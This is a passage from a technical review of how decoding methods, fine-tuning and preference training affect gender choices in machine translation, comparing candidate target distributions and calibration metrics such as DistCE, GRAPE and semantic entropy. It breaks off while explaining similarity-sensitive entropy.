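Greedy decoding writes "El" whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, while plain sampling picks it with the probability the model gives it. Sampling at a lower temperature falls between the two. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches zero the procedure approaches greedy decoding.

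| Model's probability for "El" | Outputs with "El", sampling at T = 1 | Sampling at T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 52% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |

Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set total probability, such as 0.95. If "El" has a probability of 0.96, the system discards "La" before sampling. These methods are useful because they also discard the odd tokens that derail a long text. But they don't distinguish an unlikely token that is wrong from one that expresses the other reading.

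Roberts and colleagues measured how sampling and beam search affect pronouns in German-to-English translation. To compare the two methods at equal quality, they used a fully trained model for sampling and a barely trained one for beam search, both with a BLEU score of 16.2. Where the human translation had "she", sampling also produced "she" 35% of the time, and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Some of this difference may come from the beam-search model's shorter training, because a model that has learned little about German pronouns is more likely to default to the most common English one.

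Their fully trained models provide cleaner evidence. In translation into English, where the training data contained more masculine pronouns, beam search shifted the output towards the masculine. In translation into German, it shifted the output towards the feminine pronoun "sie", which is very common because it also means "they" and "you". Beam search favours whichever form is more frequent, so it favours masculine forms only because they are usually more common in the data.

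A model can often still produce the rarer form when the usual search passes over it. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) forced beam search to include candidates with different genders, then chose among them using clues to gender in the source. This strongly improved accuracy on WinoMT for three language pairs without retraining, because the models had already given the correct form some probability. Recovering the rarer form does not always work, however. The OPUS-MT models that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested produced only masculine forms of "mechanic" for the "they" sentence, even when sampled.

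Decoding can also affect what later models learn, because developers often train a smaller model on a larger model's translations. If the larger model gives the masculine form a probability of 0.7 and uses greedy decoding, all of its translations are masculine, so f is 1 in the new training data and the smaller model learns to be certain. Sampling would pass on the 70/30 split. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that sampled translations were more varied than those from deterministic search, and that this variety made them better training material. The study measured similarity of wording, so the effect on gender is an inference from the arithmetic.

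### Instruction tuning and preference training

Many current translation systems are large language models that were trained further after learning to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the probabilities that minimize it are still the frequencies in the data, but the dataset is much smaller and usually more uniform.

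Training on rewards has a different optimum. A person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training raises the average score. If the model produces a masculine translation with probability q and a feminine one otherwise, and these earn rewards of r₁ and r₂, the average reward is q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂. This is a straight line in q, so unless the rewards are equal, the average is highest when q is 0 or 1 and the model always chooses the same gender.

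Developers often add a penalty to reward training, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The model that best balances reward against this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward. If the original model splits 70/30 between the masculine and feminine forms, β is 0.1, and the masculine form's reward is just 0.2 higher, the masculine probability rises to about 0.95. If both forms earn the same reward, the split stays at 70/30. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, is designed to reach the same solution. Whether reward training removes uncertainty about gender therefore depends partly on whether the people or programs that score translations score one form even slightly higher.

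*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argued that the gains from reward training probably came from a "peakier" distribution, in which the most probable tokens became still more probable, and not from correct tokens overtaking incorrect ones. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reported experiments in which quality improved independently of peakiness. So reward training can improve a translation model without narrowing its distribution, although it doesn't always do so.

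The best recent evidence on gender comes from two related studies. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they" and counted how often English-to-Italian models made the person masculine. They also counted how often a model got both the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence right. Llama 2, a general-purpose model, did so for 13.1% of the pairs. Further pretraining, partly on translated text, barely changed the figure (12.3%). Instruction tuning on translation tasks raised it to 36.7% and also weakened the masculine default for "they".

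In the follow-up study, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) compared two base models with three versions tuned for translation, in four target languages. They found that tuning can strengthen or weaken the masculine default. The table shows the share of masculine forms for sentences with "they".

| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
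|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (base) | 85.8% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct (from Llama 2) | 76.3% | 77.7% | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 (base) | 85.7% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 (from Gemma 2) | 78.1% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 69.1% |
| TowerPlus (from Gemma 2) | 89.1% | 92.8% | 90.6% | 89.4% |

TowerPlus was also the best of the five at using pronouns. In Spanish it got both versions right for 87.0% of the pairs, compared with 20.4% for its base model. A model can evidently become much better at following the evidence in a sentence while also becoming more inclined to write the masculine when there is none.

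An experiment on the models' internals fits this pattern. Manna and colleagues switched off up to 20 of the attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that responded most to the pronoun. This disrupted the feminine articles in sentences with "she" but left most masculine articles in sentences with "he" unaffected. The models seem to default to masculine forms and need a signal to produce feminine ones.

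These percentages do not show how uncertain a model is about any one sentence. A masculine share of 78% could mean that the model gives every person in the test a probability of about 0.78 of being masculine. It could equally mean that the model is certain about each person, always making mechanics masculine and housekeepers feminine. To distinguish these cases, researchers need probabilities or repeated samples for the same source. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled repeatedly and found that entropy differed less between ambiguous and clear sentences in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

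There is more evidence from other tasks, and most of it points towards narrowing. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the openly released model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, none of them translation, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Each figure below is a percentage of the base model's diversity.

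| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity came from fine-tuning on reasoning written by just two other models, as the cross-entropy derivation predicts for uniform data. The Instruct version was fine-tuned on more varied sources and lost less diversity at that stage, even though it started from the already narrowed Think model. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity, so reward training does not always reach the extreme solution that the arithmetic allows.

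Some of the lost diversity consisted of errors, and losing those is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that when they compared only correct outputs, 38% of the narrowing remained on a set of programming problems and 83.4% on a test of following instructions. A translation model could likewise lose variety by dropping mistranslations or by dropping the feminine reading, and a single diversity score would not show which.

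Variety of wording held up much better than variety of meaning. In story writing, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If translation follows the same pattern, a tuned model would alternate between "llamó" and "telefoneó" but always write "el mecánico". That would be the opposite of what advocates of uncertainty want, but nobody has shown that it happens.

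Training can also harm calibration, depending on its type. Nakkiran and colleagues compared how three versions of Mistral 7B answered questions. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was significantly overconfident. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text, and that it leaves the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much.

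Some models narrow the spread much more than others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked several models survey questions 200 times each. When asked for an occupation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers had an entropy of 0.73 nats, equivalent to about two equally likely occupations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's had 3.82 nats, equivalent to about 46. Rewording the question in ten ways raised Qwen's entropy to 1.91 nats, while changing the spacing and punctuation had little effect. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen regained uncertainty, because a model can be nearly certain of its answer to each wording and still give different answers to different wordings.

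### Training for coverage

If narrow data and reward training cause the narrowing, training on deliberately varied data might reverse it. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spectrum Tuning* with more than 90 tasks that have no single right answer, such as predicting people's survey responses or drawing numbers at random. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs for it in random order. The model is trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss, computed only on the outputs. Before the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over the possible outputs in proportion to how likely each one is. Later outputs train it to adjust those probabilities based on the outputs it has already seen. The model goes through the data only once, which limits memorisation.

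Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to base versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, then compared the results with the developers' base and instruction-tuned versions. On seven sets of questions from outside the training data, they measured the divergence between each model's probabilities and the true distribution, where zero is a perfect match. The instruction-tuned models averaged 0.228, the base models 0.083 and the Spectrum-tuned models 0.069. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

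Calibration also improved, though less consistently. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to a survey about values, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.223 after instruction tuning, 0.015 in the base model and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning. The Spectrum-tuned model was the best calibrated in 9 of the 15 tests of this kind.

Spectrum Tuning's larger practical gain over base models is that more of the probability falls on valid answers. Given only a description of the task, base models put about half of their probability on valid answers, while Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% there. In another test, Gemma models wrote 100 answers to each open-ended request. An average of 40.5 were both valid and distinct after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the instruction-tuned version.

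The method can also restore a spread that instruction tuning has removed. When Sorensen and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models, the average divergence was again 0.069. The training data mattered more than the starting model. With equal amounts of data, tasks with single correct answers produced a divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the varied tasks. Models trained with the method have weaker general ability than ordinary instruction-tuned models, including trouble with precise requirements such as "in five words".

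Even a better spread of probability does not show why a model is uncertain. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tried to predict which answers to questions were wrong from the uncertainty of the models that gave them. The predictions improved when they added information about which questions were ambiguous, even for models that had been Spectrum-tuned. Uncertainty alone had not distinguished questions with several good answers from questions the model could not answer.

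None of the tests of Spectrum Tuning involved translation. Applying it to the mechanic example would require many translations of each ambiguous source, but most training data provide only one. Having ten people translate each sentence, as in Ott and colleagues' collection, would be a start. The model would then learn the proportions in those translations, so if all ten translators wrote "el mecánico" out of habit, it would learn to be certain of the masculine form.

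## What the ideal distribution would be

Ordinary training teaches a model to match the frequencies in its corpus. Anyone who thinks it should match something else has to name another target distribution, meaning the probabilities the model should assign to the possible readings. The four main candidates are an equal probability for each reading, each reading's share in the population, the share of human translators who would choose each reading, and the probability of each reading given everything known about the text and its user.

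These can differ widely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of a country's mechanics are men, that 98 of 100 translators write "el mecánico" for the "they" sentence, and that the message is about a garage with two male and three female mechanics.

| Target | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Workforce statistics | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Choices of 100 translators | 0.98 | 0.02 |
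| Probability given this text and user | 0.40 | 0.60 |

### Equal shares for each reading

The case for equal shares rests on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get the same probability when no evidence favours one over another. The principle needs no data beyond a list of the readings. For gender, another argument is fairness, since an equal split favours neither group.

In their preprint, Staliūnaitė and colleagues add a requirement that supports the same conclusion. They say an unbiased model's entropy should not change when a sentence contains a cue such as a stereotyped occupation. A model that followed workforce statistics would fail this requirement, because its entropy would be 0.20 nats for an occupation that is 95% male and 0.69 for one that is evenly split. But a model that gave the masculine form a probability of 0.6 for every occupation would meet it, so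 the requirement doesn't require an equal split.

Splitting probability equally works badly when a word has one common sense and one rare one. The "bank" in "I'm going to the bank" is "banco" in Spanish if it means a financial bank and "orilla" if it means the side of a river. An equal split gives "orilla" a probability of 0.5, although nearly everyone who heard the sentence without context would guess the financial sense. That guess harms no group of people, so fairness is no reason to ignore which sense is more likely.

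The result also depends on how one counts the readings. If the only distinction is between singular and plural, English "you" has two readings, and equal shares give the singular 0.5. But the Spanish of Spain has five subject pronouns for "you" ("tú", "usted", "vosotros", "vosotras" and "ustedes"), of which two are singular, so equal shares for the five forms give the singular 0.4.

Groups of people cause a similar problem. Suppose a text mentions five mechanics, each equally likely to be a man or a woman, independently of the others. The chance that all five are women is 1/32. Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for any group that includes a man, so "los mecánicos" should get a probability of 31/32, or about 0.97. An equal split between "los mecánicos" and "las mecánicas" would contradict the assumption that each mechanic is equally likely to be a man or a woman.

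### Population statistics

If a model knows only a person's occupation, its guesses are most accurate when its probabilities match the gender make-up of that occupation. The reasoning is the same as for corpus frequencies, except that f is now the share of men in the occupation rather than the share of masculine forms in the corpus.

*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) uses the European Union Labour Force Survey to calculate the shares of men and women in each occupational group in France and Greece between 2011 and 2023. It then compares English-to-French and English-to-Greek translations with those shares.

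How biased a system appears depends on which country's job statistics are used as the reference. One system, NLLB-600M, used masculine forms about 96% of the time in both French and Greek. The published scores imply that men hold about 51% of the jobs in the French reference and 57% in the Greek one, so nearly identical behaviour counts as a larger excess in French. Neither country is obviously the right reference, because the statistics should describe the place the text is about. An English message about a mechanic in Texas is still about Texas after it is translated into French, though the model may not know where the mechanic is.

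The year matters for the same reason. The right proportions for a memoir of a hospital in the 1950s differ from those for a report about the same hospital today, and a reference that pools 13 years of data fits neither exactly. The survey's categories are also coarse, with nurses and midwives in a single group, so both get the same reference share.

For many ambiguities, no suitable statistics exist. Labour surveys do not count protesters or neighbours, and no census records how often English speakers mean "you" formally. Even for occupations, the people who appear in texts are not a random sample of the people who do the work.

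### What many translators choose

A developer could instead give the same sentence to many translators and use the share who choose each translation as the ideal distribution. This method covers every kind of ambiguity and reflects the conventions of the target language, such as the Russian habit of using "врач" for a doctor of either sex.

In *Syntactic Variance and Priming Effects in Translation*, Bangalore, Behrens and colleagues (2016) measured how much translators' choices vary. They compared how 24 translators into German, 24 into Danish and 32 into Spanish translated the same English texts. Of these 80, 52 were students. They treated the share of translators who made each choice as its probability and calculated the entropy in bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats). In their illustration, four equally popular options have an entropy of 2 bits, while options with shares of 0.50, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.17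 have an entropy of 1.79 bits.

They applied this to sentence structure, coding each clause by whether it was independent, whether it was active or passive, and what kind of object the verb took. Translators spent longer reading source sentences whose translations varied more in structure, so the measure seems to track how hard it is to choose.

This study measured a form of paraphrase variation. Its entropy increases when translators use active and passive versions of the same reading, but not when one writes "El mecánico llamó" and another writes "La mecánica llamó", because those two sentences have the same structure. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they cite the study in their preprint as showing that entropy is a suitable measure of ambiguity in human translations. Measuring ambiguity would require someone to code each translation for the reading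 it expresses.

Estimating the shares takes many translators. If 5% of translators would choose a reading, there is a 60% chance that none of a sample of ten will choose it (0.95¹⁰). With 100 translators, an observed share of 0.60 still has a margin of error of about 0.10.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) discusses this and other difficulties with treating human answers as a target. Some of the variation is error or carelessness, which is hard to separate from real disagreement. The average can also misrepresent everyone. Suppose half the translators follow a house style that requires the masculine, and the other half use each gender equally often. The overall share is 75% masculine, which describes neither half. Instructions also affect the answers, because they can invite a range of views or prescribe a single one.

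A deeper problem is that a translation doesn't show how sure the translator was. Suppose 100 translators each believe with a probability of 0.6 that the mechanic is a man. If each has to choose one form and picks the likelier one, all 100 translations will be masculine. A model trained to match them would give the masculine form a probability of 1, even though every translator was unsure. Asking the translators how likely they consider each reading, or which forms they would accept, would give a better target than counting their translations.

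### Scoring a model against people who disagree

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* why the usual measure of calibration can give the wrong result even with good human data. This measure, expected calibration error, sorts a model's predictions into bins by its confidence in its favoured answer. It compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, then averages the gaps across bins. When people disagree about an answer, researchers usually count the majority's answer as right.

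Suppose translators split 60/40 in favour of the masculine form on each of 100 sentences. A model that gives the masculine form a probability of 0.60 every time matches them exactly. Its top answer is always the majority's answer, so its accuracy is 100% while its confidence is only 60%. Its calibration error is therefore 0.40, which makes it look badly underconfident. It could reach an error of zero only by giving the masculine form a probability of 1.

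The majority vote causes this problem. If the researchers scored each sentence against one translator chosen at random, the model would be right about 60% of the time, and in a large sample its error would be close to zero.

The alternative that Baan and colleagues propose compares the two distributions directly, one input at a time:

DistCE(x) = ½ ∑ |f_c(x) − π_c(x)|

Here f_c(x) is the probability the model gives to option c, and π_c(x) is the share of people who chose it. The result is 0 when the two distributions match perfectly and 1 when they have no option in common. The paper also defines EntCE as the model's entropy minus the entropy of the human answers. The table applies these measures to sentences on which translators split 60/40.

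| Model's probability for the masculine | Calibration error against the majority | DistCE | EntCE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.67 |

Matching the entropy is not enough, because a model can match it exactly and still have the proportions backwards, as in the first row. A third measure, RankCS, would catch this error because it counts how often the model and the translators rank the options in the same order.

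They tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people judged whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hypothetical classifier that returned the human shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence after training, reduced RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03. But its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of its predictions matched the human shares almost exactly. Shares calculated from just 20 of the 100 people were much closer to the full group's shares than the predictions of either version of RoBERTa were.

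Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, found a similar limit to such adjustments. On part of the same collection, temperature scaling raised a model's average entropy from 0.345 to 0.569, close to the human average of 0.563. This nearly halved the divergence from the human shares, from 0.548 to 0.281. But the adjusted model was no longer confident about any example, even those people agreed on.

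Extra human labels worked better. Replacing 10,000 training examples that had one label each with 1,000 that had ten each lowered the divergence to 0.203 and raised accuracy against the majority label from 71% to 74%. This suggests commissioning ten translations each of 1,000 ambiguous sentences rather than one each of 10,000, although nobody has tested that for translation.

For choices between two options, *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) keeps the bins but compares the model's average probability in each with the average target probability. In a simulation, a model that matched the targets perfectly had a SMECE of zero, but its ordinary calibration error, computed after rounding every target to 0 or 1, was 0.1151 with both 500 and 10,000 cases. Averaging within bins can still hide errors. If a model gives the masculine form a probability of 0.5 in two sentences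 whose targets are 0.1 and 0.9, its SMECE is zero, while its DistCE is 0.4 for each sentence. DistCE is therefore the safer choice when every sentence has its own target.

None of these measures shows whether a split reflects ambiguity or ignorance. Baan and colleagues (2024) recommend using the predictive distribution to represent variation among people and building a separate component to estimate the chance of error.

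### The probability given this text and this user

The first three targets can leave out things the system knows. The fourth is the probability that a well-informed reader would give each reading after considering the sentence, the surrounding text, the sender, and the place and time. This target follows from the argument that a model should be no more confident than its information allows. It equals the workforce share if the occupation is the only evidence, and gives every reading the same probability if there is no relevant evidence.

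In the garage example, knowing who works there matters more than knowing the makeup of the national workforce, so the masculine probability drops from 0.95 to 0.40. The same approach works for other ambiguities. Nobody knows what share of English "you"s are formal, but "tú" is almost certain in a message to the user's brother, and "usted" is in a letter to a court.

Testing a model against this target is difficult. Leznik gives the example of a radiologist who is 70% confident that a scan shows a malignant tumour. Whether or not the biopsy finds cancer, the result doesn't show that 70% was the wrong level of confidence. Likewise, learning that the mechanic was a man would not refute a probability of 0.40. A developer can only check many cases together, for instance by asking the writers of ambiguous messages whom they meant and seeing whether 40% of the people given a 0.40 probability of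 being a man were men.

Well-informed readers can also disagree about which evidence is relevant. The garage has five mechanics, but perhaps only two of them ever phone customers, and those two may both be men. Each way of narrowing the group gives a different probability, and the groups soon become too small for reliable statistics.

There may be some evidence the system should not use. If a writer left out a person's gender to protect them, inferring it from the user's contacts would defeat the purpose. The probability of a gendered word also depends on the target language's conventions as well as on the person's likely gender.

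### Parity or predictive accuracy

For gender, the main dispute is whether a model should give each gender an equal share or match real-world shares. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues call these standards normative correctness and predictive accuracy, and credit the distinction to Deery and Bailey's *The Bias Dilemma* (2022). Deery and Bailey instead call the second standard "descriptive accuracy", and they apply it to how people use language, not to who holds which job, so it means matching corpus frequencies rather than labour statistics. For example, a model that closely associates "woman" with "homemaker" is descriptively accurate if its training texts do the same, whatever share of women are homemakers.

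Deery and Bailey support the case for normative correctness by explaining how a model can amplify bias. Many more people read its outputs than wrote the biased texts it learned from. Seeing the bias repeatedly makes readers more likely to believe or repeat it, and their writing may later train other models. A developer who takes this seriously has a reason to choose parity even for a mostly male occupation.

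They argue that accuracy matters because unwelcome facts can be useful. Their example is image searches for "CEO" at a time when women led 5% of the 500 largest American companies. Showing a higher proportion of women might weaken a stereotype, but it would also hide an inequality that someone might want to correct. They compare this to an imaginary camera that blurs out anything morally objectionable, which would be useless for identifying a robber. They conclude that either choice has a drawback, and that the right one depends on the application's purpose.

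Others doubt that the models are accurate. Deery and Bailey report that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue that training texts leave out marginalised people, so nobody can claim that a model reflects how people in general use language. Yoav Goldberg replied that reflecting the language of the training corpus is at least as valid an aim as reflecting the world as someone thinks it should be.

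Deery and Bailey point out that their dilemma arises only when an output is objectionable because it is accurate. This is less common in translation than one might expect from the dispute. Suppose 60% of the people in an occupation are men and a system uses the masculine 99% of the time. Parity requires 50% and accuracy 60%, so the system would have to use many more feminine forms to meet either standard. The two standards require opposite changes only when the system's share of masculine forms is between 50% and the share of men in the occupation, as when it uses the masculine 80% of the time for an occupation that is 95% male.

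The argument about useful information also seems weaker for translation than for image search. People rarely read a message from a garage to learn how many mechanics are women. A better reason to want accurate probabilities is that a system can use them to decide what to do. If every occupation gets 50/50, the system can't use the probabilities to identify which sentences carry the greatest risk of a wrong guess.

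Deery and Bailey suggest leaving the model accurate and correcting for bias in its outputs, as some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen instead of trying to make the jury less prejudiced. In translation, fairness would then affect the rule for choosing a form. A system that shows both forms when the less likely one reaches 0.2 would always use the masculine for an occupation that is 95% male, which is the wrong form for every woman in it. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would make the system show the feminine too, without raising the model's probability for it to 0.5. Parity is still appealing where outputs follow the probabilities directly, for example when a developer samples translations to train another model.

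### GRAPE, a score for distance from a target

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues developed a score called GRAPE (Gender Ratio Probabilities) that works with either standard:

GRAPE = (p − p_ref) / p_ref

Here p is the share of translations that use a given gender, and p_ref is the share in the chosen reference. Zero means a perfect match, and 1 means the gender appears twice as often as in the reference. If a system uses the masculine for an occupation 80% of the time, its masculine score against parity is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If 10% of workers in that occupation are men, its score against the workforce is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 7.

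Part of that increase is real, because 80% is further from 10% than from 50%. The rest comes from dividing by a smaller reference share. The lowest possible score is always −1, but the highest is 1/p_ref − 1, which grows without bound as the reference share shrinks.

| Men in the reference | Score at 80% masculine | Highest possible score | Plain difference, p − p_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |
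| 10% | 7 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 3.5% | 21.9 | 27.6 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 79 | 99 | 0.79 |

Between the second row and the last, the score grows more than elevenfold while the plain difference rises by only 0.09, so an average over many occupations can depend mostly on the few with hardly any men. The size of the score also depends on which gender is used. The translations in the second row have a masculine score of 7 but a feminine score of (0.2 − 0.9) / 0.9 = −0.78. With two genders, the size of the plain difference equals DistCE and has none of these problems.

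### What two audits found

To test systems with this score, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built GAMBIT, a set of 9,805 English texts that mention a person's occupation but not their gender. They searched more than 250,000 real texts, but these covered only 43 of the 436 occupations in the international classification they used. They then had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations, about 22 texts per occupation. Experts in gender studies and social policy removed texts that were unnatural or revealed the person's gender.

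Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek, and Claude labeled the gender of each translated occupation. On separate texts with known answers, Claude's labels were correct 98.3% of the time in French and 99.5% in Greek. On average, fewer than 15% of translations left the gender open, and the score excludes them.

The parity scores imply that between 79% and 98.5% of the gendered translations were masculine, depending on the system and language. On average, 374 of the 436 occupations received the same gender more than 80% of the time, and 293 of those always did. Only about 30 occupations received each gender between 30% and 70% of the time. Most of the one-sided occupations were masculine, but nurses and midwives were mainly feminine.

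The systems' translations did not always reflect the gender balance of the workforce. Most systems made secretaries masculine in French more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of French secretaries in 2023 were women. This is wrong by the standard of either parity or accuracy. The outputs correlated slightly more strongly with stereotype ratings from 1975 than with the labour statistics. The correlation with the ratings was higher in 11 of 12 comparisons and equal in the other, but the difference was never more than 0.13.

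*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* applied the same score to translations from Basque. Its 1,827 sentences are adapted from WinoMT, whose gendered English pronouns become genderless in Basque. Fifteen systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and fourteen of those also translated them into French. The reference figures came from the Basque public employment service and were for July 2025.

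GPT-5's gender shares by occupation correlated with these figures at 0.487 in Spanish, the highest of any system, and at 0.424 in French. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest correlation in Spanish, at 0.066. The systems preferred the masculine even for occupations in which nearly everyone is a woman. Readers can calculate the masculine shares for Spanish from the study's scores, averaged over the systems.

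| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Masculine GRAPE score | Implied masculine translations | Excess over the share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% | 82 points |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% | 91 points |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% | 82 points |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% | 81 points |

The study identifies housekeeper as the occupation that the systems most consistently over-represent as masculine. Its GRAPE score is almost twice that of tailor. Yet housekeeper has the lowest masculine share of the four occupations, and tailor has the largest excess in percentage points. Housekeeper ranks first mostly because only 3.5% of housekeepers are men. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the Spanish score for cashiers is 6.9, but the highest possible score for a workforce that is 86.8% female is 6.6.

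### Correlation and single outputs

A correlation with labour statistics measures whether a system's masculine share rises and falls with the share of men, whatever the levels are, so it does not show that the system is calibrated to those statistics. In an invented example, three occupations are 10%, 50% and 90% male, and a system uses the masculine for them 90%, 94% and 98% of the time. The correlation is 1, although the first two masculine shares are 80 and 44 points too high.

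In the GAMBIT results, EuroLLM, a language model built for European languages, had the highest correlation of the six systems with the French labour data, at 0.65. It still used the masculine about 93% of the time, against a reference of about 51%. In Greek, the larger NLLB model had the lowest correlation (0.21) but the overall masculine share closest to the workforce's. A calibrated system would do well on both measures, tracking the differences between occupations and matching the overall share.

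Both audits collected one translation of each text and counted genders across texts, so neither measured the probabilities inside the models. Greedy decoding always outputs the more likely form, so if an occupation is masculine in every translation, the model could have given the masculine form any probability above 0.5. Beam search can produce the same result at some probabilities below 0.5.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues infer from the 293 occupations with only one gender that models rigidly associate certain jobs with certain genders. The outputs are certainly rigid, which is what matters to most users, but part of the rigidity could come from decoding. The Basque study set the temperature to 0 for several of its language models to make the results reproducible, and it acknowledges that this hides the variability users would ordinarily see.

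Sampling one translation of each text would not solve the problem either. Like the masculine shares that Manna and colleagues counted, it would not show how uncertain the model is about each person's gender. Measuring that requires either sampling several translations of the same text or using the model's probabilities.

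## Measuring uncertainty about meaning instead of wording

A researcher who samples many translations of the same source still needs to measure how much they disagree. Entropy over whole sentences, which can be estimated by averaging −ln p(y | x) over the samples, counts harmless differences in wording as well as differences in meaning. A model that splits evenly between the synonyms "llamó" and "telefoneó" has the same entropy, 0.69 nats, as one that splits evenly between a masculine and a feminine translation.

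Longer sentences make this worse, since a model can word them in thousands of ways. Cheng and Vlachos (2024) argue in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy* that uncertainty in translation is mostly about wording rather than meaning, except in cases such as ambiguous sources. A measure of a model's confidence should therefore depend on how much its sampled translations differ in meaning. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried three such measures, which all use 128 sampled translations of a source but differ in which samples they treat as alike.

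### From samples to a score

Suppose a model translates the "they" sentence 128 times. The samples might split evenly by gender, with 64 of "El mecánico llamó" and 64 of "La mecánica llamó". They might lean masculine, with 110 of the first and 18 of the second. Or they might vary only in the verb, with 64 of "El mecánico llamó" and 64 of "El mecánico telefoneó".

Semantic entropy groups samples by meaning. To do this, it uses an entailment model, a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

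1. The entailment model compares the samples, and those that entail each other go into the same group.
2. Each group's share of the 128 samples serves as its probability.
3. The score is the entropy of these shares.

The two verbs both mean "phoned", so samples that differ only in the verb should form one group and score zero. Staliūnaitė and colleagues expected that translations differing only in gender would not entail each other. If the entailment model finds no entailment between them, the even split scores 0.69 nats. But the masculine and feminine sentences describe the same call about the same repair, and an entailment model could easily classify them as equivalent. All 128 samples would then form one group and score zero, however the genders were divided. This is less likely with "I saw her duck", because "Vi su pato" and "La vi agacharse" describe different events. Semantic entropy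 may therefore work better for some other ambiguities than for gender.

Gender entropy replaces the entailment model with a grammar-analysis program, which finds the Spanish noun for "mechanic" in each sample and labels its gender. The rest of the calculation is the same. A 64/64 split gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With 110 masculine and 18 feminine samples, the shares are 0.859 and 0.141, and the entropy is

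−0.859 ln 0.859 − 0.141 ln 0.141 = 0.13 + 0.28 = 0.41

Similarity-sensitive entropy, or S3E, uses degrees of similarity instead of groups. It comes from ecology, where researchers wanted a measure of biodiversity that accounted for how similar the species were. By this measure, a wood with two kinds of oak is less diverse than one with an oak and a pine. For translations, the calculation goes as follows.

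1. An embedding model turns each sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The cosine of the angle between two lists gives the similarity S of the two samples, which is 1 for identical sentences.
3. The surprisal of each sample is −ln of its expected similarity to a translation drawn from the model.
4. The score is the average surprisal.

The surprisal is I(y) = −ln E[S(y, y′)], where y′ is another draw from the model. If the masculine and feminine sentences have a similarity of 0.9 and the model splits evenly between them, every sample has a similarity of 1 to half the draws and 0.9 to the other half. Its expected similarity is 0.95, so the S3E is −ln 0.95, or only 0.05 nats.

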